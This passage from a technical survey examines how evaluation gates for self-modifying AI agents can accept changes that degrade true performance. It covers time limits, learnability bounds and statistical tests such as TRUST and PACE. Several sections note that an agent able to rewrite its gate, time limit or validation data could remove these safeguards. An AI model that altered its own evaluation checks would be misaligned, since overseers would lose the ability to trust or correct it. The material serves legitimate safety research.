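This matters for language-model agents because a reviewer that reads a proposed change may use much less computation than the changed agent will use on its tasks. Theorem 3 does not apply to such a reviewer, even if the tasks have a time limit. Either the reviewer would have to run the agent on the tasks, or designers would have to accept that the reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

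Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also rely on a time limit, but theirs makes self-reference possible. They study a program that simulates its own code for at most $T$ steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. Without the limit, the simulation might never end, and they could not use the recursion theorem to construct the program. This is compatible with Theorem 3 because their limit applies to the simulated run, and the program doing the simulation may run longer. No program can replay its whole run within that same run, but it can replay part of it. For example, a program with ten million steps available can replay its first million.

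As in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, evaluation needs a limit because Rice's theorem implies that any evaluator that always halts is either unsound or incomplete for real improvements. Judging only what happens within $T$ steps avoids this problem, but the evaluation then misses improvements or damage that take longer to appear.

### A rising measured score and a falling true score

A program's *measured score* is the number of tasks it solves within the time limit, and its *true score* is the number it solves eventually. With only one task, a modification that the searcher in Theorem 3 accepts can't lower the true score, because the new program solves the task. With several tasks, an accepted modification can lower it, and Proposition 2 gives a series of modifications that each raise the measured score and lower the true one.

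Suppose there are six tasks. The initial program, $p_0$, solves all of them, but too slowly for the time limit. Each modification makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another:

| Program | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | fails | 1 | 5 |
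| $p_2$ | fast | fast | slow | slow | fails | fails | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | fast | fast | fast | fails | fails | fails | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score must accept all three modifications. After the third, the program solves half as many tasks as it did at the start. None of these programs refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it. The gate does not detect this loss because it stops measuring before the slow programs finish.

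The damage is limited because the two scores differ only in the time limit. A task solved within the limit counts towards both, so the true score is never below the measured one, and its minimum rises as the measured score rises. With six tasks, at most three modifications in a row can raise the measured score and lower the true one. After a fourth, the measured score would be at least 4 and the true score at most 2, which is impossible. However, a single modification can do more damage than the three in the table. Replacing $p_0$ with a program that solves task 1 quickly and fails the rest would lower the true score from 6 to 1.

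The minimum no longer holds if the measurement can overrate a program in other ways, for example if a reward model gives credit for wrong answers. The measured score could then reach 6 while the true score fell to 0.

Whether the modifications in the table are improvements also depends on whether slow answers are useful. If the plant will be dead by the time a slow program decides to water it, the measured score is closer to what the designers want than the "true" one, and the modifications are improvements. They are harmful if the time limit exists only to keep tests short.

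### Re-evaluation with a larger budget

Designers can detect this kind of damage by testing with a longer time limit. Suppose the usual limit is 1,000 steps and the slow answers take about 1,100. A test with a limit of 2,000 steps would give the four programs scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3 and reveal the decline. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends keeping a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one.

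The extra testing time can be moderate. If the longer time limit is ten times the usual one and tests use all the time allowed, applying the longer limit after every tenth modification roughly doubles the total testing time. Applying it after every modification would multiply the total by ten.

No fixed limit is long enough for every case. If slow answers took 3,000 steps, the same series of modifications would also pass the 2,000-step test, and one can construct such a series for any limit. Re-evaluation also doesn't bound the damage between two long tests, since a single modification can remove most of the true score. How fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the timing of the long tests is an open question.

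Gumbau Mezquita proves a related result for safety properties, which a program either has or lacks. For any limited checking procedure that does not reject correct evidence, some sequence of self-modifications passes every check while the program violates the property throughout. For example, a program may behave correctly in every situation the procedure examines and break a rule in another. Such programs may be rare, and the proof does not show how likely a real system is to produce one.

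Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a program's next modification, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This is true if the certifying algorithm has to give a correct answer for every possible modification. A proof-checking gate does not have to, because it may reject safe modifications. Suppose such a gate accepts a new program for the plant robot only with a proof that the program waters after every dry reading. The robot could keep changing its response to moist readings forever and would still water after every dry one. But the robot must not be able to modify the gate or any time limit on the gate's tests. In the design by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, the program stores its time limit $T$ in its own code, so a modification can change it.

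## Modifications that enlarge what a learner can represent

A gate that tests each candidate on known tasks measures only its performance on those tasks, but a learning agent must also handle new cases. Whether an agent's success on past data carries over to new cases depends partly on how many rules it could have chosen from, because in a large enough set some rule will match the data by chance. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that enlarge their own set of rules. Each enlargement may improve the fit to the agent's data, yet a long enough series can remove any guarantee that the agent will learn from a finite sample. Wang, Dorchen and Jin later corrected the main theorem and renamed the paper *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

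### Learning from a finite sample

Suppose the plant robot has a better sensor, which returns a moisture reading between 0 and 100. A gardener labels some readings "water" or "wait", and the robot needs a rule that gives the right label for new readings. Learning theorists call such a rule a hypothesis, and they call the set of rules available to the learner its hypothesis class. One simple class consists of the threshold rules, "water if the reading is below $a$", with one rule for each number $a$.

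A class is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can learn it to any desired accuracy from a number of examples fixed in advance. For every ε and δ above 0, there must be a number $m$ such that, given $m$ independent examples, the algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a rule whose error, the probability of mislabelling a new reading, is at most ε. The same $m$ must work for every correct rule in the class and every distribution of readings, which makes the guarantee distribution-free.

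Threshold rules meet this standard even though there are infinitely many of them. To prove this, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, mark off a band of readings with probability ε on each side of the correct threshold. If the sample contains a reading from each band, any threshold that fits the sample has an error of at most ε. All $m$ readings miss a given band with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$, so they miss at least one band with probability at most $2e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This probability is at most δ with $m = \ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples, which is 74 for ε = δ = 0.05.

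The general test for learnability uses the *VC dimension*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced. A class *shatters* a set of readings if it contains a rule for every way of labelling them. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single reading either way, but no threshold rule labels the higher of two readings "water" and the lower "wait".

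Polynomial classifiers are more flexible. They water where a polynomial $p(x)$ is positive and wait elsewhere. A polynomial of degree $n$ changes sign at most $n$ times, so classifiers of degree $n$ can produce any labelling of $n+1$ readings, but not alternating labels on $n+2$. Their VC dimension is therefore $n+1$. If the degree is unlimited, the class has infinite VC dimension.

A class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. An infinite dimension rules out learnability because, for any sample size $m$, the class shatters some set of $2m$ readings. If only these readings occur, all equally often, the sample covers at most half of them, and every labelling of the rest agrees with some rule in the class. The algorithm can only guess those labels, so for some correct rule its expected error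 is at least 1/4. Finite VC dimension is also the condition for learnability when the labels contain mistakes and the learner only has to come within ε of the best rule in its class.

### The reachable envelope

In the model of Wang and colleagues, the agent has a hypothesis class $H_t$ at step $t$ and uses the rule from that class with the lowest training error. It replaces the class whenever it can prove that the replacement immediately raises its utility, which it computes from the data it has. A Gödel machine also requires a proof, but its proof must cover the rest of the machine's lifetime.

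The *reachable envelope* is the union of all the classes that the agent's own choices can lead to:

$$G_{\text{reach}} = \bigcup_{H \text{ reachable}} H.$$

Their Theorem 1 states that distribution-free guarantees survive self-modification if and only if this union has finite VC dimension. If the dimension is at most $K$, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\left|R(h) - \hat R_S(h)\right| \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} \quad\text{for every } h \text{ in } G_{\text{reach}},$$

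apart from logarithmic factors. Here $R$ is the true error, $\hat R_S$ is the error on the $m$ training examples, and $c$ is a constant. The inequality covers every rule in the union at once, so it holds whatever path the agent takes. If the dimension is infinite, the argument about $2m$ readings applies to the union.

The first version of the theorem required only a common limit on the VC dimension of each reachable class, which is not enough. Suppose every class contains a single rule and so has VC dimension 0. An agent that switches classes whenever the new rule fits better may still be able to reach every polynomial classifier. Searching this unlimited set of rules one class at a time is no safer than searching it as a single class.

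The VC dimension of the union of reachable classes depends on how many there are as well as on their size. The union of a million single-rule classes has VC dimension at most 19, because shattering 20 readings takes $2^{20}$ rules, which is more than a million. But the envelope also includes classes that the agent would have chosen if its data had been different. With 1,000 proposals at each of 100 steps, there are about $1000^{100}$ possible outcomes, and the VC dimension of the union could be as high as 996.

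Other modifications affect the guarantee mainly through the envelope. A new network architecture matters because of the rules it can represent, and no new training algorithm can restore the guarantee once the envelope has infinite VC dimension. Moving to a different computer usually changes only the speed. The exception is a computer with a fixed, finite memory, which Wang and colleagues prove cannot learn thresholds over all whole numbers. If a memory can hold only $N$ different rules, then among any $2^N+1$ numbers there are two that every one of those rules labels the same way. If the correct threshold lies between those two numbers and an agent is tested only on them, equally often, it is wrong half the time. On an ordinary computer, these numbers would be far too long to occur in practice.

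### Raising the degree step by step

Suppose the plant needs water when the reading is between 5 and 30, and a reading below 5 means the sensor has fallen out of the soil. A fifth of readings are below 5, two fifths are between 5 and 30, and two fifths are above 30. The correct rule is a polynomial classifier of degree 2. The gardener mislabels 5% of readings, so even this rule has an error of 5%.

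The robot has 200 training readings. Ten have wrong labels, and these ten lie well away from each other and from the edges of the ranges. The robot starts with degree 1 and may raise its degree by one at each step. Its utility is the share of training readings it labels as the gardener did, plus a tiny bonus for a higher degree.

| Degree | Error on training readings | Error on new readings |
|---|---|---|
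| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 4.5% | about 5.4% |
| 22 | 0% | about 9.5% |
| 382 | 0% | up to about 95% |

To match one wrong label, the polynomial must change sign two more times. It then also mislabels nearby new readings, which make up about 1 in 200 of all readings. Degree 22 is enough to match all ten wrong labels. At degree 382, some polynomials give the wrong label everywhere except in tiny intervals around the 190 correctly labelled readings. They fit the training data perfectly, so the robot has no basis for rejecting them.

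Without a cap on polynomial degree, the robot's utility rises at every step and it never stops modifying itself. Its envelope contains all polynomial classifiers. With a cap at degree 4, the envelope has VC dimension 5, and the robot can match only one of the ten wrong labels.

The endless growth depends on the bonus. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with such a bonus keeps enlarging its class forever if it can always find an enlargement that does not worsen the fit. Without the bonus, this robot would stop at degree 2, because degree 3 does not improve the fit. If it still had no bonus but could raise its degree by two at a time, it would stop at degree 22. With a larger sample containing more mistakes, it would reach a higher degree, so its envelope would still have infinite VC dimension.

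The robot's underlying fault is that it has the wrong utility function. The gardener cares about new readings, but the robot maximises its fit to old ones, so it can rate a rule almost perfectly even when that rule is nearly always wrong.

Excess capacity may also make an agent harder to correct. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that an agent with too much capacity for the available feedback can treat each correction as a special case. If the gardener corrected ten labels, the robot could match them by adding 20 changes of sign, without changing the rest of its rule. A robot limited to degree 2 would have to move the edges of its watering range.

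Their experiment offers only weak support. They trained one model up to a fixed budget and another beyond it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915, while the gap between test and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The gain in accuracy from a fixed set of corrections fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044, but this difference is much smaller than the reported variation of 0.003 to 0.004. Both models also had the same hypothesis class, so the experiment did not test the effect of enlarging it.

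### The Two-Gate rule

To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a modification only if it passes two tests:

$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_{\text{new}} \subseteq G_K, \quad \mathrm{VC}(G_K)\le K.$$

$\hat R_V$ is the error on a separate validation set, and τ is a margin above 0. $G_K$ is a family of rules that the designers choose in advance and that includes the agent's initial class. The number $\varepsilon_V$ is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta_V$, the validation error of *every* rule in $G_K$ is within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true error. When this holds, each accepted modification lowers the true error by at least τ:

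$$R(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) + \varepsilon_V \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - \varepsilon_V - \tau \le R(h_{\text{old}}) - \tau.$$

For the plant robot, let $G_K$ contain the polynomial classifiers of degree at most 4 whose five coefficients each take up 16 bits. There are at most $2^{80}$ of them. For a finite family, a standard inequality gives

$$\varepsilon_V = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|G_K|/\delta_V)}{2n_V}},$$

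where $n_V$ is the number of validation examples. With 20,000 examples and $\delta_V$ = 0.05, $\varepsilon_V$ is about 0.038. If τ is 0.01, the validation error must fall by at least 0.087. Moving from degree 1 to degree 2 lowers it from about 0.23 to 0.05, so the robot accepts. Degree 4 then fails the first test because it makes the error slightly worse, and anything above degree 4 fails the second.

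The margin also limits how many modifications the agent can accept. Each one lowers the true error by at least τ, so there can be at most $(R(h_0)-R^*)/\tau$, where $h_0$ is the first rule and $R^*$ is the lowest error in $G_K$. For the robot, this limit is 0.18/0.01 = 18. The first test allows at most two modifications on the same validation set, because the validation error starts at 0.23 and must fall by 0.087 each time.

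The acceptance rule is so strict that it may reject real improvements. It is certain to accept an improvement within $G_K$ only if the true error falls by at least $4\varepsilon_V+\tau$, or about 0.16. The revised paper also gives a weaker guarantee about the final result than the first version did. It compares the agent's final rule with the best rule in the class where the agent stopped, which may be worse than the best rule in $G_K$.

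In return, the robot can test any number of proposals on the same validation set without raising the 5% chance of failure, provided that the designers chose $G_K$, $\varepsilon_V$ and τ without looking at that set. The designers can let the cap rise as training data accumulate. Wang and colleagues suggest making it proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, so with 100 times as much data, the cap would be ten times higher and the statistical error would still be about three times smaller.

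### Guarding the gate

An agent that can rewrite the Two-Gate rule can remove the cap. The revised guarantee therefore requires either that the agent cannot change the gate or that every permitted change keeps the envelope within $G_K$. Designers could meet the second condition by letting the agent lower $K$ or raise τ, but not raise $K$ or lower τ. If the agent could rewrite the gate's code freely, someone would have to determine what the new code accepts, and no procedure can decide this for all programs.

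In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues list several ways to protect a gate from outside, including hardware limits, external approval and monitors that the agent cannot alter. They acknowledge that each has limitations. Omohundro's argument about a second agent also applies, since the cap does not restrict a program that the agent builds and runs elsewhere.

The validation data also need protection, because adding, deleting or relabelling examples could help the agent defeat the guarantee. Reading the data does not help it do so, since the guarantee already covers every rule in $G_K$.

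### Data that the agent changes

The theorem and the Two-Gate rule assume that all examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A robot that acts on its predictions breaks this assumption. If it waters whenever the reading falls below 30, it will rarely see readings between 5 and 30 again, and the validation set will no longer resemble the readings the robot encounters. The guarantee therefore suits a program that only makes predictions.

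### Learning with infinite VC dimension

Infinite VC dimension rules out a single sample size that works for every distribution and every correct rule, but a weaker guarantee may remain. The first version of the paper therefore goes too far in concluding that an agent without a capacity limit has "entered a regime where no learning guarantee is possible".

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the class of all polynomial classifiers as their example. A learner can choose the rule that minimises training error plus a penalty that increases with the degree. It then needs only a finite number of examples to do almost as well as any given polynomial classifier, though the number depends on that classifier's degree. Not knowing the degree in advance adds relatively few examples, which they estimate at about 30% more for a rule of degree 22 when δ = 0.05. An agent whose utility function included this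 penalty instead of the bonus could raise its degree without limit and still learn.

A similar guarantee covers any rule that a computer can store as a program. If the programs are in a suitable code chosen before the data arrive, then with probability at least 1 − δ every program $h$ satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{|h|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $|h|$ is its length in bits. A program of 10,000 bits that fits a million examples perfectly has a true error of at most about 7%. An agent could therefore keep enlarging its class and still have a valid limit on its error at each step, as long as its programs stay short relative to its data.

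### Large neural networks

A real machine has finite memory, so its envelope has finite VC dimension and Theorem 1 formally guarantees that it can learn. But that dimension may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ rules. By the formula for finite families, reducing $\varepsilon_V$ to 0.1 would take about 550 billion validation examples. With a million examples, the required fall in error would be greater than 1, so the Two-Gate rule would reject every modification.

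The rule is more practical for an agent that keeps its network frozen and changes only a short text. If the text has 1,000 characters of 8 bits each, about 280,000 examples are enough for the same accuracy. Testing only the proposed modifications can require far fewer examples.

Large networks often predict well on new data even when they have more parameters than training examples. Theorem 1 covers the hardest possible distributions, and real data may be much easier to learn from. For example, the perceptron algorithm can learn in infinite-dimensional spaces if a wide enough gap separates the two kinds of example, even though the class of all linear rules there has infinite VC dimension.

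Wang and colleagues accept that a single large model may generalise well, but argue that the risk accumulates when an agent enlarges itself hundreds of times. In one of their small experiments, an agent without a cap ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 with a cap. This shows that uncontrolled growth can do harm, but not that it would in large networks. Theorem 1 does not predict how often it would.

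They also give a guarantee that does not depend on the number of parameters. For smooth losses and a standard form of gradient training, the expected gap between true and training error is at most

$$\frac{2LG}{m}\,M e^{\beta M},$$

where $M$ is the sum of all the training step sizes, and $L$, $G$ and β measure how sharply the loss can change. Limiting $M$ therefore limits the gap even for a very large network. But the proof requires the training schedule to stay the same if someone replaces a single training example, which excludes an agent that adjusts its own training in response to how well it fits the data.

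## Statistical tests for accepting a series of modifications

Most self-modifying agents built on language models change only their *harness*, which is the prompts, tools, stored memories and code around a frozen model. Designers can hardly prove what a new sentence in a prompt will do, and they may not have enough data for a guarantee that covers every harness the agent could write. They can instead test only the modifications the agent proposes, by running the old and new versions on the same sample of tasks. The results are noisy because the sample is small and the model may answer the same question differently each time.

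### Accepting every higher score

The simplest gate, called *greedy*, accepts a modification whenever the new version scores higher on the sample. Suppose a modification fixes 3% of tasks and breaks 5%, so the true score falls by 2 percentage points. On a random sample of 40 tasks, the new version scores higher about 23% of the time. If an agent proposed 30 such modifications, a greedy gate would accept about seven, and the agent would lose about 14 percentage points.

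Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe a case from APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. In round 17, the agent proposed checking each program against the first example in the problem before finishing. On 40 problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate accepted the change. On 300 problems that the gate never used, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of these problems asked for the possible number of days off in a Martian year. The new version ignored leftover days after the last full week, and the check against the first example could not catch this mistake because that example contained only full weeks.

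Reusing test data makes the problem worse, since the agent can adapt to the tasks in the sample. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues let an agent use the same 20 examples to propose and test modifications for ten rounds. The examples came from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent's score on the 20 examples rose by 24.4 points. Its score on 100 other questions was 5.1 points above its starting level after the first round but 2.2 points below it by the tenth.

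One accepted modification stored the answer to a test question about a Lady Gaga album, so the agent got that question right the next time. But the agent also retrieved this memory for other questions containing the word "album", and then dropped articles it needed to answer them. The score on the other questions fell from 54.6% to 48.0%, as 13 answers got worse and none improved.

### Three kinds of guarantee

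A statistical gate accepts a modification only if its results would be unlikely for a bad one. Existing gates limit different kinds of mistake.

*PACE* (2026) limits the chance of a false acceptance in each round, for example to 5%. It compares the two versions task by task and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The limit is *anytime-valid*, meaning that it holds whenever the test stops. But false acceptances can still accumulate over many rounds. If an agent proposed 30 useless modifications and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 79%.

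The Statistical Gödel Machines of Wu and colleagues limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. Test $k$ has an error allowance $\alpha_k$, and the allowances add up to at most δ. The chance of at least one false acceptance cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most δ, even if later proposals depend on earlier results. One schedule is $\alpha_k = \delta/(k(k+1))$. With δ = 5%, it allows a 2.5% chance of error in the first test, 0.045% in the tenth and 0.005% in the thirtieth.

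TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, limits the expected share of accepted modifications that are harmful, where the share is zero in a run with no acceptances. If every proposal is harmful, a single acceptance makes the share 100%, so the same limit applies to the chance of accepting anything. TRUST is more lenient than a whole-run limit of the same size only when some of the agent's proposals are worth accepting.

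Stricter guarantees cause a gate to miss more improvements. *PACE* describes a correction across rounds as unnecessary, and reports that one such correction was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. Simulations by Wu and colleagues partly support this view. With a 5% limit on each test, between 3.4% and 4.0% of 40-round runs contained a false acceptance, compared with at most 0.2% under a 5% limit for the whole run. Nearly all the difference came from modifications that had no effect, and the gate with the whole-run limit ended with lower scores in all four settings.

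The small error allowances for later tests explain part of this result. Suppose a modification wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%. With up to 512 comparisons, Wu and colleagues' test detects the improvement 29% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 5% of the time at the smaller error level allowed for the tenth test. No test could detect it more than 15% of the time at that level with the same amount of data. They also prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the expected total number of acceptances is finite, so the system eventually stops changing even if it could still improve.

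### How TRUST decides

Let $\Delta$ be the true score of the candidate minus that of the current version. TRUST tests the hypothesis

$$H_0:\; \Delta \le -\varepsilon,$$

which states that the candidate is worse by at least a tolerance ε. It accepts the candidate if it can reject this hypothesis. With ε = 0.10, the candidate does not have to be better, but there must be good evidence that it is less than 10 points worse. Medical researchers use the same kind of test, called a noninferiority test, to compare treatments.

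The gate then runs both versions on one task after another. Let $D$ be the difference in their scores on a task, between −1 and 1, and let $Y = (1+D)/2$. A win for the candidate gives $Y = 1$, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. If $H_0$ is true, the average of $Y$ is at most $u = (1-\varepsilon)/2$, which is 0.45 for ε = 0.10. The evidence starts at 1, and each task multiplies it:

$$M_m = \prod_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 + \eta\,\frac{Y_i - u}{u}\right].$$

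$M$ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets a fraction η of it against $H_0$. With η = 0.5, a win multiplies the money by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. If $H_0$ is true, the bet is fair at best, so the gambler's expected money is at most 1, no matter when they stop. Statisticians call a quantity with this property an *e-value*. Under $H_0$, the chance that $M$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at 100 would expect to have more than 1.

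The results from round 17 would not have been enough. If all four improvements had been full wins, the evidence would have ended at about 10.6. Even in the most favourable order, with both losses last, it would have peaked at about 42.

TRUST also makes its test harder to pass when tasks are reused. It raises $u$ by β times the probability that the next task has already appeared in an earlier round. With 200 tasks available, 40 used in the first round and β = 0.01, $u$ is 0.452 at the start of the second round. The guarantee assumes that reuse inflates the average of $Y$ for a harmful candidate by no more than β, which here means 2 percentage points of score. Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating β from data.

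The amount of evidence TRUST requires depends on an error budget $q$, the largest permitted expected share of harmful acceptances. Let $B_t$ be the budget left before round $t$, and let $R$ be the number of modifications accepted so far. The gate sets

$$\alpha_t = \rho_t B_t (R+1), \qquad B_{t+1} = B_t - \frac{\alpha_t}{R+1},$$

and accepts the candidate once the evidence reaches $1/\alpha_t$. By default, $\rho_t$ is 1 divided by the number of rounds left, including the current one. There is also an upper limit on $\alpha_t$.

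Suppose the budget is 0.1 and there are ten rounds. In round one, $\alpha_1 = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so the candidate needs evidence of 100. The round uses 0.01 of the budget, which leaves 0.09. In round two, $\rho_2$ is 1/9. If the gate accepted the first candidate, $\alpha_2 = \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.09 \times 2 = 0.02$, and evidence of 50 is enough. If it rejected the first candidate, the second candidate also needs evidence of 100. After four acceptances, the evidence required falls to 20.

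The gate can relax its standard as it accepts more modifications, because each mistake is then a smaller share of the total. A harmful candidate passes in round $t$ with probability at most $\alpha_t$. If it passes, the run contains at least $R+1$ acceptances, so this mistake adds at most $1/(R+1)$ to the final share. The expected addition is at most $\alpha_t/(R+1)$, which is the amount the round uses up. These amounts never total more than $q$, so the expected share of harmful acceptances is at most $q$.

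A language model may raise or lower $\rho_t$ after reading the proposal and the results of earlier rounds. The guarantee holds no matter how poor the model's advice is, because the model must decide before the test and cannot use more than the remaining budget. The advice made little measurable difference. In one comparison on HotpotQA, the final score was 44.9% with the advice and 43.8% without it, each with a standard error of more than 1 point.

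### Results on three benchmarks

Gao and colleagues tested five gates on HotpotQA, APPS and DROP, a benchmark of reading questions that require steps such as counting. They used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and ran each gate five times, for 30 rounds per run, on each of the six combinations of benchmark and model. The agent could change its reasoning instructions, its choice of source material, its memory and its workflow. In each round, they tested one candidate on up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200. They used a further 300 tasks to measure the true effect. TRUST used $q$ = 0.30, ε = 0.10 and β = 0.01.

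The table gives averages over the six combinations. *Maximum drawdown* is the largest fall from an earlier score to a later one.

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted modifications that were not improvements | Improvements accepted | Maximum drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.963 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
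| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.047 |

The 45.59% and 2.78% figures include modifications that made no difference, so the share that did harm is smaller. Only two of TRUST's 30 runs contained such an acceptance.

TRUST is clearly more reliable than the greedy gate, but their final gains are close, and the greedy gate gained more in two of the six combinations. PACE had even fewer bad acceptances than TRUST, although it has no guarantee across rounds, but TRUST accepted more of the real improvements.

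The Statistical Gödel Machine gates accepted almost nothing, even though Gao and colleagues allowed them a 50% chance of a false acceptance over the whole run. With 40 tasks, the Hoeffding version requires a measured gain of more than 32 points in the first round and about 47 points in the tenth. It was designed for larger samples. In Wu and colleagues' own experiment with an image classifier, each test used 25,000 comparisons, and the gate accepted a gain of 11.9 points and then rejected a candidate whose measured difference was −0.02 points.

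The starting agents also had deliberate faults. The HotpotQA agent, for example, had instructions to answer with the first article title it saw. These faults made large early gains possible, and large gains are the easiest to detect with 40 tasks. An agent that already works well would have fewer large gains available.

### Losses within the tolerance

Under TRUST's guarantee, a modification is harmful only if it lowers the score by at least ε. If ε is above 9 points, ten accepted modifications that each lower the score by 9 points could take an agent from 95% to 5%, and the share of harmful acceptances would still be zero. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies of this kind of gradual decline, called "bio-creep", in medical prediction models.

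The test itself makes such a decline unlikely at first. With η = 0.5 and 40 fresh tasks, a modification that lowers the score by 5 points has at most a 3% chance of reaching evidence of 100. But after nine acceptances the required evidence could be as low as 10, and the same calculation then guarantees only that the chance is at most 30%.

The tolerance ε had a large effect. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TRUST accepted nothing when ε was 0. At ε = 0.10, it gained 11.6 points, and 10% of the accepted modifications were not improvements. At ε = 0.15, the gain was the same, but the share of non-improvements rose to 58% and the maximum drawdown to 5.3 points, about as bad as the greedy gate.

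*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives a stronger guarantee for the whole sequence. Its gate considers separately the tasks that the current agent fails and those it handles well. Let $Z$ be the current failure rate, $L$ the contribution of the failed tasks to the overall gain, and $D$ the average size of the change on the other tasks. Then

$$\text{overall gain} \;\ge\; L - (1-Z)\,D.$$

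If the agent fails 40% of the time and $D$ is at most 0.05, an $L$ above 0.03 guarantees an improvement. The gate subtracts allowances for estimation error and accepts a modification only if the result, $\Delta_k$, is still positive. Under the theory's assumptions, except with a small probability that designers choose in advance, the final agent's expected score exceeds the first agent's by at least the sum of the $\Delta_k$ for all accepted modifications, so the series as a whole does not lower the score.

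However, this gate cannot approve any modification once the expected score is high enough, because it counts the whole permitted change on successful tasks as a possible loss. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time, the gate permits a change of 0.05, and the estimation errors add up to 0.03. The gate then stops approving modifications when the expected score reaches $1 - 0.9 \times 0.05 - 0.03 = 0.925$. A second version of the rule measures the candidate's actual losses instead and can approve improvements above this limit. But as the score approaches 1, the remaining gains become smaller and the number of test runs needed to confirm them grows without limit.

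An experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, shows how many good candidates a strict gate can reject. An agent produced 288 candidates using three methods. Later tests on separate tasks indicated that about a third met the targets for improvement and for limited change elsewhere, but the gate had approved only two. One rejected candidate raised the score on those tasks by at least 5.6 points, with 95% confidence, but the gate's 48 test tasks had not provided enough evidence to accept it.

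### When the agent produces its own data and tests

These guarantees, like the Two-Gate rule's, may no longer hold if the agent's behaviour changes the tasks it meets later, for example by attracting different users. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, surveys this problem across several kinds of learning. Guarantees against forgetting assume that the learner does not influence which tasks arrive, and convergence results for training on preferences assume that the preferences stay fixed. An agent that generates its own tasks and trains its own reward model breaks both assumptions. Sengupta stresses that this removes the guarantees but does not mean the agent will fail.

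Sengupta's gate for harness modifications subtracts a penalty from the measured gain. The penalty is the difference between the two versions' reward distributions, multiplied by a number that measures how strongly the agent's changes affect its future data. Designers must know an upper bound on that number. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* also includes a correction for users who respond to a modification, which also requires knowing an upper bound on their response before deployment. Sengupta does not prove that the combined gate is safe when the agent generates both the proposals and the data.

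Like the Two-Gate rule, the evaluator needs protection from the agent. Wu and colleagues put the scoring code, test data and record of the error budget in a protected layer, and their guarantee covers only modifications outside it. Sengupta's agent writes some of its own tests when it repairs software. It keeps a test only if the test fails on the unrepaired code, and a separate set of hidden tests measures the final result. Requiring this initial failure removes tests that would pass without the repair, but a test can fail for a reason unrelated to the fault.

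Even tests that people write may miss most changes. In an experiment by Pu and colleagues on the coding agent mini-swe-agent, the project's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed the program's behaviour. Automatically selected test suites rejected 59.9% of these revisions and wrongly rejected 4.0% of those that left the behaviour unchanged.

Sengupta tried the wider system on 52 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In single runs, it raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. Sengupta left out the gate for harness modifications because it took too long, so these runs provide no evidence about whether the gate works.

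### Measured drift

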